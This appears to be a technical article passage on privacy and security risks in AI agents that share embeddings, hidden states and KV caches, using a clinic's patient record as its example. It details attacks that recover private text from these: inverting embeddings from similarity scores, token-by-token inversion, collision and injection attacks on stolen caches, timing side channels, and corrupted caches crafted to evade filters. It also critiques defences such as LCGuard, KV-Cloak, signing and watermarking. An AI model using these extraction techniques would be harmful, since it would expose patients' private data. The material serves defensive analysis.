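Ordinary database encryption doesn't provide this protection. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) reports that the major vendors encrypt only disks and connections. Weaviate, for example, recommends encrypting the disk, but its vectors remain readable in memory and through the query interface. The clinic therefore has to put its own service in front of the database and block direct access.

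The service has to be trustworthy because it handles every question and note in readable form. If another company runs it, that company can read them too, unless the search works on encrypted data, for example with homomorphic encryption. Agents also can no longer analyze the vectors themselves, such as by grouping similar notes.

Search results can still reveal more than the clinic intends, especially if the service returns similarity scores. Suppose an agent may learn that a note exists but not read it, and the service reports how closely the note matches each question. If the vectors have length 1, each score is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the question's embedding and the note's. The agent can compute the question's embedding itself if it has access to the same model. Each score then gives one equation about the note's embedding e, and n questions give

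s = Qe, so e = Q⁻¹s

where s contains the scores and the rows of Q are the embeddings of the questions. With text-embedding-3-small, 1,536 sufficiently different questions and precise scores would reveal the entire vector, ready for an inversion attack. A secret rotation wouldn't help, because it leaves the scores unchanged. The service should withhold the scores, since rounding them would only make the attacker ask more questions.

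Search results without scores can also reveal private information. If the service finds the ten closest notes and then removes the forbidden ones, a search for "Ana Ruiz diabetes" might return seven notes, while "Ana Ruiz asthma" returns ten. The difference suggests that three hidden notes match the first search. Applying the permissions before the search prevents this leak. But an agent that is allowed to see which notes match, though not to read them, can still search for one diagnosis after another and see which note ranks first.

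The clinic can limit how many queries each agent makes and look for long runs of similar ones. Limits slow down an attacker who needs thousands of queries, but someone who already suspects diabetes may need only two or three. The scheduler doesn't need to search the notes, so the clinic can deny it access to the service.

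## What do shared hidden states and KV caches reveal?

Agents that use latent communication pass on much more than a single embedding, often the vectors for every token at every layer. They do so mainly for speed, since it saves the sender from writing a message, the receiver from rereading it, or both.

### How agents pass on internal state

The simplest case is a group of agents that all run the same model. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system for this called LatentMAS. It works as follows:

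1. The first agent reads the question and its own instructions, which fills its KV cache.
2. Instead of choosing a token, the agent feeds its latest hidden state back in as the next input. It repeats this for up to 80 steps, and the cache grows by one entry each time.
3. The system copies the agent's cache at every layer and places it in front of the second agent's cache.
4. The second agent does the same and passes everything on. Only the last agent writes text.

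A hidden state from the top layer doesn't have the same statistical pattern as an ordinary input vector, so LatentMAS first multiplies it by a matrix

W ≈ W_out⁺ · W_in

where W_in is the model's table of input vectors, W_out is the matrix that turns hidden states into scores for each token, and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. The system computes W once and needs no training.

On nine benchmarks, LatentMAS produced 71% to 84% fewer output tokens than agents that exchanged text, and it ran about four times as fast. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6%, but not in every test. On a set of easy science questions, it rose from 96.4% to 98.6% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and fell from 99.1% to 98.8% with the 8-billion-parameter version. Zou and colleagues calculate that latent steps can be up to 471 times as efficient as text, but that figure comes from a theorem with a strong assumption about how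 models represent meaning, not from a measurement.

Different models can't read each other's caches directly. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, called a fuser, to make one model's cache usable by another. Both models read the same question, then the fuser combines their caches and adds the result to the second model's cache. A learned switch at each layer can leave out the first model's contribution. The combined system was about 3% to 5% more accurate than the same models exchanging text, and 2.5 times as fast on average.

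Cache-to-Cache saved time almost entirely because the first model didn't have to write out its analysis. In a test with two very small models, a text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds per question, and the first model spent 1,312 of those writing. Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the fuser.

A mapper lets a second model use the first model's cache instead of reading the text. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a source model that reads the text, a mapper that converts its cache, and a target model that answers from the converted cache. Developers build a mapper by running the same texts through both models and fitting a function that makes the source's converted cache resemble the target's own.

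That function can be simple. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) uses ridge regression, the same penalized least-squares method that Zero2Text uses to convert embeddings. In the pairs of related models where it worked best, the target model kept 73% to 98% of its normal accuracy. Baser and colleagues report that the method made the reading phase 2.7 to 25 times faster.

Repeated conversion does serious damage. Baser and colleagues passed caches back and forth between two Qwen models using a different mapper, and after three conversions, accuracy on math word problems fell from about 91% to 8%. Accuracy was still 71% on a multiple-choice test that needs only a single-token answer, so an operator who checked only short answers could miss the drop.

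Models with the same architecture but different fine-tuning may not need a mapper. *DroidSpeak* recomputes a few layers of the other model's cache and reuses the rest, which made prefill about three times as fast.

### The receiver inherits what the sender read

Zou and colleagues prove that an agent receiving a LatentMAS cache produces the same output as if it had received the earlier agents' outputs directly. They present this as lossless communication. For privacy, it means the sender can't leave anything out. If the clinic's coordinating agent has read all ten fields of Ana Ruiz's record, a scheduling agent that inherits its cache can draw on all ten. There is also no message for a filter to check.

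The cache also grows as it passes along a chain of agents. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes each agent forwarding the memory it received, plus the entries for its own prompt and reasoning. The fourth agent therefore holds the inputs and latent reasoning of the first three.

Deleting the cache entries for the diagnosis before the hand-off wouldn't reliably remove it. Fu and colleagues gave a model worked examples followed by a question, deleted the cache entries for the examples, and let the model answer from the entries for the question alone. It got 62.3% of the questions right, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples and 63.4% when it kept their entries. Most of the benefit survived the deletion, so the remaining entries depended on the deleted text, though this doesn't prove that anyone could reconstruct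 it.

The same caution applies to compression. *KVMARK* describes a method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions in a cache, chosen by how much attention they receive. The remaining positions may be the sensitive ones, or may contain information about the dropped ones.

### How big is a KV cache?

Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, has 32 layers and is 4,096 numbers wide, according to the specifications in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025). It stores a full-width key and a full-width value for each token at each layer, so one token takes

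2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers

At two bytes per number, the cache for each token takes 524,288 bytes, or about half a megabyte. The sentence "Ana Ruiz has diabetes and prefers mornings." is 43 bytes of text. If the model splits it into ten tokens, its cache takes 5.2 megabytes, about 120,000 times as much. The cache for a 4,000-token medical history would take about 2.1 gigabytes and need 17 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

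Newer models usually have smaller caches because groups of attention heads share their keys and values. Even so, Liu lists the overhead of transferring caches as the main limitation of LatentMAS and one of two for Cache-to-Cache. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) observes that the cache becomes most of what agents communicate. Sharing caches makes most sense between machines in the same data center. The clinic and an outside scheduling company would usually do better with text.

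### Do different texts always give different states?

Several parts of a transformer individually discard information. Normalization, for example, removes a vector's scale. Researchers could therefore reasonably suppose that two prompts might produce the same hidden state, which would make it impossible to tell from that state which one the model had read.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state of the last token in prompt s, for a model with weights θ. Their theorem states that, with probability one,

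s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

A function with this property is called injective. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The model is a standard decoder-only transformer, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Common activation functions such as GELU qualify.
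- Its initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, as they normally do.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof takes two different prompts and considers the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The function h is real-analytic because the model is. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights for which the two states differ, so h isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where h is zero. The last part of the proof shows that a training step can stretch or bend the space of weights but can't squeeze a region with volume into that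 set.

Someone could still build a model that is an exception to the theorem, for instance by giving two tokens exactly the same input vector. Rounding is a more practical exception, because the theorem applies to exact real numbers. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more sequences of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a final state. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, and the limit applies only to an attacker who has a single vector.

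In practice, Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions. They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models. They then appended every word in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts whose states were closest together, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. The smallest distances were far above one millionth, their threshold for a collision. Rounding the weights to four or eight bits produced no collisions either.

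### Recovering the text one token at a time

The theorem shows that the information is there but doesn't give a way to extract it. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm called SipIt to do that. It needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of one layer. It doesn't work from the last position's state alone, and they leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

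SipIt relies on the fact that a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose a curious recipient has the hidden states for "Ana Ruiz has diabetes", and each word is one token:

1. The attacker runs candidate first words through its own copy of the model. Only "Ana" produces the first stolen state.
2. With "Ana" fixed, the attacker tries candidates for the second word. Only "Ana Ruiz" produces the second state.
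3. The attacker continues in the same way until it reaches "diabetes".

SipIt needs at most T × V attempts to recover a prompt of T tokens, where V is the vocabulary size. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is 2.56 million attempts, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take 128,000 to the power of 20. SipIt also uses the gradient, the direction in which a change to the input would bring the states closer together, to try likely candidates first.

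On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. It took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits, it recovered all 50 ten-token prompts in about nine minutes each and tried 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still recovers the prompt from noisy stolen states if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

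### Where gradient-based recovery fails

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a slower attack related to SipIt. SipIt tests a real token at every step, whereas this attack starts with an artificial input vector and gradually adjusts it until the resulting hidden state matches the stolen one. It then looks up the closest real tokens, tests them in order and chooses one.

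In tests on ten-token prompts with GPT-2 Small, the method recovered 35% to 97.5% of web prompts completely, depending on the settings. The most important setting was the number of nearby tokens it tested as candidates at the end. It recovered 66.9% of the prompts with 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps. The fastest setting, with 100 candidates, recovered 10% of prompts taken from Wikipedia.

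Most failures involved common function words, which have many close neighbors among the input vectors. The attack recovered words with specific content almost perfectly. These failures therefore give the clinic little protection, because an attacker who can't tell "the" from "a" may still recover "diabetes".

One wrong token can make every later guess wrong, since each guess builds on the earlier ones. The attacker can detect this from the accumulated mismatch, which by the end of a prompt was about ten billion times larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones. The attacker can then find the first wrong token and try again.

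These limits come more from the method than from the hidden states. On the same 100 prompts, SipIt recovered everything and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 18 to 31 for the gradual approach. GPT-2 Small is also a tiny model from 2019, and ten tokens is shorter than most messages.

### Do deeper layers or noise protect a long prompt?

Dong and colleagues tested attacks on much longer texts. They considered two situations in which someone might see a model's hidden states. In one, a user's device runs the first layers and a company runs the rest. In the other, an outside auditor checks hidden states for signs of errors or misuse.

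To recover a prompt from hidden states, the attack adjusts artificial input vectors for the whole prompt together, then looks up the nearest token for each. This becomes unstable for states from deep layers, so there the attack builds each input vector from a few thousand fixed directions and adjusts only how much of each to use, which leaves fewer numbers to adjust. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, it recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with a token-matching score of 87 out of 100. Many of the errors were near misses, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

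This attack recovered fewer texts exactly from deeper layers. With Llama 2 and texts of up to 63 tokens, it recovered 48% exactly from layer 8, 32% from layer 16, 27% from layer 24 and 4% from layer 32, the last one. But SipIt took only slightly longer on deep layers than on shallow ones in GPT-2 Small, and Nikolaou and colleagues found that the states of different prompts typically move further apart with depth. The drop therefore probably comes from the difficulty of adjusting a whole prompt at once.

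An attacker without the model's weights can train a translator from hidden states to text if they can run their own texts through the model and see the resulting states. Dong and colleagues trained one on about 9,500 general texts. With Llama 3.3 70B, it scored up to 91 on descriptions of mental-health problems. It did worse on programming problems, which were less like its training texts, and it sometimes omitted whole sentences.

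They then tested whether the sender could disrupt the translator without ruining the model. They measured the damage to the model by the drop in its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25%.

| Change | Effect on the model | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding weights to 4 or 8 bits | Slight loss at 4 bits, none at 8 | Almost none |
| Setting 70% or more of the numbers to zero | Close to guessing | Similarity still above 70 out of 100 |
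| Noise on the input vectors, level 0.01 | Below 40% | Almost none |
| Noise on the input vectors, level 0.05 or 0.1 | Close to guessing | Attack fails |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5,000 | Mild loss | Almost none |

None of these changes stopped the translator while leaving the model useful. The last row uses an ε of 5,000, which gives practically no privacy guarantee, so it is weak evidence about differential privacy at the strengths people normally choose. At those strengths, the noise made the model useless.

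The similarity score overstates the attack's success because it measures closeness of meaning. In an earlier test, a method that recovered no correct tokens still scored 44. An attack that scores just above 70 may therefore recover the topic of a text but few details. The attack that adjusts input vectors, however, failed at every level of differential privacy noise the team tried, so an operator who tested only that attack would have concluded that a little noise was enough.

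### Three attacks on a stolen KV cache

In ordinary use, a KV cache is easier to steal than hidden states because the host keeps it. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow in the Cache* that services usually store caches and move them between machines without encryption, since encrypting gigabytes would slow down every reply. Even services that process prompts inside protected hardware may store the cache outside that hardware.

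Luo and colleagues developed three attacks for someone who has both the cache and the model's weights:

- **Inversion** undoes the calculation. A value is v = xWᵀ, where x is the vector that enters the attention step and W is a matrix from the model's weights, so x = v(Wᵀ)⁻¹. In the first layer, x leads directly to the token. This requires a matrix that has an inverse, which many newer models lack because their keys and values are narrower than their hidden states.
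- **Collision** works like SipIt but compares cache entries. The attacker runs candidate tokens through its own copy of the model, most likely ones first, and accepts one whose entry is unusually close to the stolen entry. If the attacker can also run known texts through the victim's model, it can measure how close a correct match should be and set a better threshold.
- **Injection** loads the stolen cache into the model and adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content". It needs the cache for every layer, while the other two work with one.

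The attacks were tested on 1,000 real prompts to chatbots. The scores below are ROUGE-L scores, where a perfect copy gets 100. In the last column, the victim ran a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the attacker had only the original.

| Attack | Layer | Llama 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | First | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision | First | 50.0 | 82.5 | 63.3 |
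| Collision | Middle | 56.2 | 44.3 | 22.7 |
| Collision, better threshold | First | 100 | 99.4 | 86.8 |
| Collision, better threshold | Middle | 100 | 99.4 | 12.2 |
| Injection | All | 68.7 | 44.7 | 42.1 |

When the attacker had the right model and a well-chosen threshold, the collision attack recovered almost everything from any layer. Fine-tuning gave some protection, mainly in the middle layer. No attack did better than chance when Luo and colleagues tried a different model, using Llama 7B to attack a cache from Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained separately.

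Injection recovers less but requires no search, and Luo and colleagues argue that it also works on caches from which the host has removed less important entries. When agents share caches, injection differs little from normal use. A scheduling agent that inherits the clinic's cache is supposed to continue from it, and anyone who can send that agent an instruction can ask it to repeat the earlier context.

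### A table that reads mapped caches

A mapper removes the protection that comes from using a different model, because it converts the cache into the form the target model uses. Baser and colleagues show in an appendix that if the target model is public, someone who intercepts a converted cache can read it with a copy of that model, without the source model or the mapper.

The attack uses the cache's first layer. The keys and values in this layer are computed before any attention takes place, and a token's vector receives information from other tokens only through attention. Each key and value therefore depends only on its own token, except that many models rotate each key according to its position. The attacker knows the position and can account for the rotation.

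1. The attacker runs every token in the target's vocabulary through the first step of the model and stores the resulting keys and values in a table. This takes little work and only has to happen once per model.
2. For each position in the intercepted cache, it takes the first-layer key and value.
3. It finds the closest entry in the table and writes down that token.

Suppose the table has the invented values (0.9, 0.1) for "diabetes", (0.2, 0.8) for "asthma" and (−0.5, 0.3) for "mornings". The mapper is slightly inaccurate, so the converted cache contains (0.8, 0.2). The distance to "diabetes" is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The distances to "asthma" and "mornings" are 0.85 and 1.30, so the attacker reads "diabetes". The mapper's errors would have to be several times larger to change the result.

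This also shows why the inversion attack's score of 0 on Llama 3.1 8B didn't mean the model was safe. The matrix in that model has no inverse, so the attacker can't calculate the input from an arbitrary value. But the attacker can calculate the value for every possible token in advance, because there are only about 128,000 of them.

Baser and colleagues tested the table on 500 invented private records, such as medical intake forms and bank disputes. Each record had ten fields, including names, social security numbers and diagnoses, and a field counted only if the attacker recovered it exactly. With their standard mapper for Qwen models, the attack recovered 94.6% of all tokens, including every field in all 500 records.

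Other mappers leaked about as much. Those for Qwen and Ministral models leaked 94.5% to 100% of tokens. Those for Llama models were less accurate in the first layer and leaked 79.4% to 94.1%. At that rate, most long numbers couldn't be recovered, since a single wrong digit makes a social security number useless. Names and diagnoses still could be, so Ana Ruiz's diabetes would be exposed.

The sender could leave out the first layer, but deeper layers also leak the text. Baser and colleagues trained simple classifiers on public text to predict each token from a deeper layer of a converted Qwen cache. The classifiers got 51% to 86% of tokens right, but the paper doesn't report how many complete fields this revealed. The target also needs the first layer to work normally, and it can't compute that layer without the text. Baser and colleagues conclude that any useful mapper has to reproduce the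 first layer, so a better mapper makes the attacker's job easier.

### Learning from a fast reply

An attacker can learn something from a KV cache without obtaining it. Many services keep the caches of recent prompts. When a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the service reuses the cache for those tokens and replies sooner. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that reuse caches this way. The faster reply leaks information only if a service reuses one customer's cache for another customer.

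In that case, an ordinary customer can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send the guess and time the reply. A fast reply suggests the guess was right. The attacker then extends the guess and tries again, gradually reconstructing the prompt. Some services also move requests whose beginning is already stored to the front of the queue, which gives the attacker a second signal.

Luo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because modern systems store caches in blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and reuse a block only if all 16 match. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^80 possible blocks. But an attacker would have to search all of them only if they knew nothing about the text. An attacker who knows the clinic's instructions and the pattern of its notes, and wants to learn only which of 200 conditions Ana Ruiz has, needs at most 200 guesses if the rest of the block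 is predictable.

A service can prevent this by never sharing caches between customers, but replies can then take much longer to start. Wu and colleagues found that without cache reuse, Mistral 7B took up to 14 times as long to produce the first token of its reply to a 10,000-token prompt. Their system shares only the parts of a prompt that a detector classifies as harmless, so any sensitive text the detector misses remains exposed.

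Separating customers also doesn't separate the people who use one customer's account. If patients write to the clinic's booking agent, all their messages reach the model through the clinic's account and come after the same instructions. A patient wouldn't need to know those instructions to test a guess about another patient's message, because the clinic's software would add them automatically.

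## Can direct sharing of model state be made safe?

A raw KV cache gives its recipient nearly everything the sender read, in a form the operator can't check by eye. To share one safely, the clinic would have to remove Ana Ruiz's diagnosis while keeping the cache useful to the next agent. It would also need a way to detect tampering and some assurance that the receiving model behaves as safely as it would after reading text.

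### Training a transform against an attacker

Asif and colleagues built LCGuard to remove private data from caches before agents share them. The sender runs a small neural network that rewrites the keys and values of each token. For a key k, the network computes

k′ = k + W₂ · GELU(W₁ · LN(k))

LN rescales the vector, W₁ compresses it to a quarter of its width, GELU applies a standard nonlinear function, and W₂ expands the result back to full width. The network then adds this correction to the original key. It processes values the same way, using separate matrices.

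Training requires examples with the private input marked, such as a diagnosis. It also requires an opponent, a second network called a decoder, which sees the shared caches and tries to reconstruct that input. The two networks take turns:

1. The decoder trains while the transform stays fixed. Its reconstruction loss depends on the probability it assigns to the true private input. If it gives "diabetes" a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit. If it gives one in 200, the loss is 7.6 bits.
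2. The transform trains while the decoder stays fixed. It tries to minimize

L_task − β · L_rec

where L_task measures how badly the agents perform their task, L_rec is the decoder's loss, and β sets how much privacy counts. Because of the minus sign, the transform benefits when the decoder fails. (The paper's main formula prints a plus sign here, but its text and training algorithm describe subtraction.)

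After training, the operator discards the decoder and keeps the transform. In the per-agent version, each decoder receives the cache from a single hand-off. In the full-system version, the decoder receives every cache the agents exchange, so the transforms are also trained to hide facts that an attacker could piece together from several hand-offs.

The table shows results for a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents on PrivacyLens, a benchmark that tests whether agents respect the privacy norms of a situation. An attack succeeded if a judge model rated the decoder's reconstruction as having the same meaning as the private input. The other scores run from 0 to 1.

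| Method | Attack success | Task score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw caches | 87.1% | 0.720 | 0.780 |
| PrivAct: train agents to write discreetly | 84.5% | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| ADAPT: add noise to the caches | 33.2% | 0.420 | 0.285 |
| LCGuard, per agent | 25.9% | 0.671 | 0.650 |
| LCGuard, full system | 21.6% | 0.710 | 0.710 |

The full-system version cut attack success by three quarters and barely changed the task score, though helpfulness fell by 0.07. Adding noise gave weaker protection and ruined the agents' work. PrivAct hardly affected the attack, because an agent can leave a diagnosis out of its answer and still have it in its cache.

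LCGuard also kept most of the speed of latent communication. In a test on AgentLeak's scenarios, agents that shared raw caches took 24% as long as agents that exchanged text, and agents with LCGuard took 28%.

Increasing privacy reduces usefulness. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 81% of the time without protection. With protection, raising β from 0.05 to 2 lowered attack success from 52% to 19.5%, but it also lowered the task score from 0.745 to 0.610 and helpfulness from 0.775 to 0.535.

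### Why a failed decoder proves little

A decoder's success shows that the private input was in the cache, but its failure doesn't show that the input was absent. Let S be the private input and M the caches that the attacker sees. H(S) is the attacker's uncertainty about S beforehand, and H(S | M) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal attacker who has M. The information that M contains about S is then

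I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M)

No decoder can have an average loss below H(S | M), because that would require knowing more than M reveals. Therefore

I(S; M) ≥ H(S) − L_rec

An experiment with a decoder can measure only the right-hand side, which is a lower bound. Suppose Ana Ruiz could have any of 200 equally likely conditions, so H(S) is 7.6 bits. If the decoder's average loss is also 7.6 bits, the bound is zero. The cache might contain nothing about her condition, or it might contain the full 7.6 bits in a form that this decoder never learned to decode, and LCGuard's training rewards both outcomes equally.

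Asif and colleagues tested stronger decoders, which recovered more. A simple two-layer network succeeded in 28.5% of cases, a two-layer transformer in 32.0% and a four-layer transformer in 36.5%. The trend gives no reason to think that 36.5% is the ceiling, since even the largest of these decoders is tiny next to the language models an attacker could adapt. They don't specify whether they trained these decoders from scratch against the finished transform. That would be the more demanding test, because a real attacker would study the transform the clinic had deployed.

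The transform's design is also a concern. The network adds the original vector back at the end, so its narrow middle layer limits only the change made to that vector. Each key or value can change in at most a quarter of its possible directions, and anything in the other three quarters reaches the recipient unchanged. This weakness undermines Asif and colleagues' argument that the narrow layer limits how much fine detail gets through. The transform that Roopa and Roopa broke on input vectors had the same weakness.

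The paper also describes applying the transform to the final layer's keys and values. LatentMAS, one of the systems the transform protects, passes on every layer's cache, and the paper doesn't explain what happens to the caches of earlier layers. If they are sent unchanged, an attacker could ignore the final layer and match first-layer entries to tokens, as in the attacks on stolen and converted caches.

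Some of the reported numbers also look unreliable. For Qwen3-8B and Llama 8B, every method has the same attack success and helpfulness figures on PrivacyLens as on AgentLeak, to three decimal places. Separate measurements on two benchmarks would almost never match that closely. The Qwen3-4B figures in the table above do differ between the benchmarks.

Asif and colleagues acknowledge that LCGuard offers no formal guarantee and that its results depend on the chosen decoder. Even if those results hold, about one private input in five remains recoverable. LCGuard may be acceptable as an extra precaution between two agents that the clinic runs itself, but it doesn't justify sending an outside company a cache built from Ana Ruiz's full record.

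### Scrambling a stored cache

Keeping outsiders from reading a service's stored caches is an easier problem, because the service can scramble a cache and unscramble it before use. Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak to do this, mainly for services that run the model inside protected hardware but store the caches outside it.

KV-Cloak works on blocks of 16 or more tokens. If the rows of K are the keys in a block, it stores

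K′ = S · P · (K + A) · M

S and M are secret invertible matrices, A is a secret mask, and P shuffles the rows randomly, with a new order for each block. The order of the rows doesn't affect the model's calculations, because each key already includes its token's position. The mask contains unusually large numbers that let the server work out each block's shuffled order without storing it.

The shuffling was meant to prevent a known attack. With only S and M, an attacker who could submit chosen texts and see the scrambled results could solve for the matrices, much as matched pairs reveal a secret rotation of embeddings. Luo and colleagues argued that shuffling made this calculation infeasible, because a block of 16 rows has about 21 trillion possible orders.

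In the paper's tests, KV-Cloak reduced the results of all three attacks to the level of random text. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.8% on MMLU both with and without it. KV-Cloak added about 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, or 0.45% of the time needed to process the prompt. Standard AES encryption took about 3,000 milliseconds, but this was with an unoptimized test program, and a production system would probably encrypt much faster.

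KV-Cloak no longer looks secure. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) reports an attack that recovered every token from caches protected by KV-Cloak, across eleven models and 3,000 real prompts. The attack loses the order of the tokens, but the words "Ana", "Ruiz" and "diabetes" from Ana Ruiz's note would be damaging in any order. A program that put the recovered tokens back in a plausible order produced texts very close in meaning to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947. The attack also identified specific sensitive values with 97.5% accuracy.

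The paper proposes a replacement called VEILKV. KV-Cloak also passed every test its designers ran, so the clinic should wait for other researchers to attack VEILKV before trusting it. Ordinary encryption is slower, but cryptographers have studied it for decades.

Even perfect scrambling would not protect a cache handed to the scheduler. The scheduler's model needs the unscrambled keys and values to continue from the cache, so the clinic would have to give the scheduler's system the means to undo the scrambling. The scheduler could then extract all ten fields. Scrambling and encryption control who can open a cache, but they can't limit what an authorized recipient extracts from it. LCGuard tries to impose that limit, which is why it has to damage the cache permanently and why its success is much harder to verify.

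### Signing a cache

Nobody can read a KV cache to check that it matches the message sent with it. *When Latent Agents Lie*, by Luís Brito and Carlos Baquero, studies what happens when the two differ. Several specialist agents each held part of the evidence for a question. Each sent a coordinator a short readable message along with its full KV cache, and the coordinator answered from the caches.

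Agents that shared caches got 33.8% of 65 questions exactly right, compared with 23.1% for agents that shared text. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance. Each question required about 279 megabytes of cache.

Corrupting one specialist's cache reduced the share of correct answers to zero, although that specialist's readable statement still looked normal. A verifier that checked the statements recovered only part of the lost accuracy, because it had no access to the caches. A filter for unusually large numbers caught all the crude corruptions, but none of the 65 caches the researchers had optimized to pass it.

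Brito and Baquero therefore recommend authenticating the cache instead of looking for anomalies. The sender writes a manifest, which lists:

- the specialist's identity, the session and the model
- a hash of the readable statement
- the shape and format of the cache
- a SHA-256 hash of the cache's contents

The sender then computes a tag from the manifest and a secret key, using a standard method, HMAC. The recipient hashes the cache it received, recomputes the tag and compares it with the sender's. Changing a single number in the cache changes the hash, and an attacker who lacks the key can't produce a matching tag. Because the manifest also includes the hash of the statement and the session, the attacker can't pair a genuine cache with a different statement or reuse it in another session.

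The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. This test replayed recorded descriptions of the caches because the researchers hadn't kept the full contents. In separate tests on real cache data, the check also caught a change to a single value, a wrong session and a wrong key. Perfect scores are normal for this kind of check because it relies on established cryptography instead of a learned detector.

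When a check fails, the coordinator can drop that specialist's cache or use its readable statement instead. Dropping the cache restored accuracy to 33.8% on the 65 questions, while using the statement gave 18.5%. On 100 questions from another benchmark, HotPotQA, accuracy was 45% with the cache dropped and 46% with the statement, compared with 47% before the attack.

Unlike TLS, a manifest stays with the cache, so it also covers the cache in storage or on an intermediate server. But like TLS, it doesn't protect against a compromised sender. A compromised specialist can correctly sign a malicious cache, so the recipient can verify who sent the cache but not whether its contents can be trusted.

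An HMAC also uses the same key on both sides, so the scheduling company could produce a valid tag as easily as the clinic. If they later disagreed about what the clinic had sent, the tag wouldn't prove who was right. A digital signature, which only the sender can create, would be better between separate organizations.

### A watermark inside the cache

In *KVMARK*, Marjan Beheshti and Ronghua Xu put the evidence of origin into the cache itself. A secret key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and value vector, and assigns a plus or minus sign to each selected number at each position. The sender adds a small amount with that sign:

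v′ = v + α·σ, where σ is +1 or −1

To check the cache, a program multiplies the selected numbers by the same signs. The original values tend to cancel out, while the added amounts all become positive. The program turns the result into a score for how clearly the mark is present. Without the key, the mark looks like ordinary variation.

The watermark had no clear effect on accuracy. Four Qwen3-4B agents solved 92.4% of a set of math problems with it and 92.0% without it. On medical questions, the score fell from 71% to 69%, which is within the margin of error. Adding the watermark took 224 milliseconds for 14 tokens, and Beheshti and Xu say the time grows in proportion to length. At that rate, a 4,000-token medical history would take about a minute, though faster code could reduce this considerably.

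The watermark works well for checking whether a cache came from someone with the right key. Across 1,500 hand-offs, the lowest score with the correct key was 0.291, and the highest with a wrong key was 0.007. The sender can also derive the key from the question it is answering, to stop an attacker from reusing an old cache for a new question. This reduced successful replays from 500 out of 500 to 1.

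The mark is supposed to be fragile, so that any harmful change to a genuine cache breaks it. The paper reports 100% detection under every attack, but "detection" here means that the mark was still present. The check accepts any cache that scores above 0.01, and every altered cache did, so a recipient using this threshold would have accepted them all.

| Change to the cache | Average score | Correct answers |
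|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Harmless rounding to 8 bits | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Targeted alteration | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Heavy noise | 0.036 | 1.0% |

A stricter threshold would catch the heavy noise but not the targeted alteration, which ruined the answers even though it disturbed the mark less than harmless rounding did. Genuine scores typically vary by about 0.009, so a drop of 0.005 wouldn't stand out.

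Beheshti and Xu also compared 500 caches before and after an attacker changed them, and report that the scores for individual layers showed exactly which layers had changed. A recipient has only the version that arrived, so it would have to notice small departures from a typical score. An HMAC detects all of these changes with certainty, but it would also reject the harmless rounding unless the sender signed the cache after the rounding.

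Unlike the tested manifest, the watermark can reveal that an agent threw away its input and made up a replacement. Agents add to a cache without changing the earlier entries, so the first agent's mark should still be there several hand-offs later. It appeared in all 500 caches in normal operation, but in at most 5 of 500 when an agent had replaced its input. Manifests could probably detect this too if each agent signed its own part of the cache and the last recipient checked every part. Neither method catches an agent that keeps the earlier entries and adds something false.

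The sender has to sign or mark the final version of a cache, because compressing it, running it through LCGuard or converting it for another model changes its values. If a separate mapper converts the cache in transit, the original tag no longer matches, and the recipient has to trust whoever runs the mapper.

### When another model has done the reading

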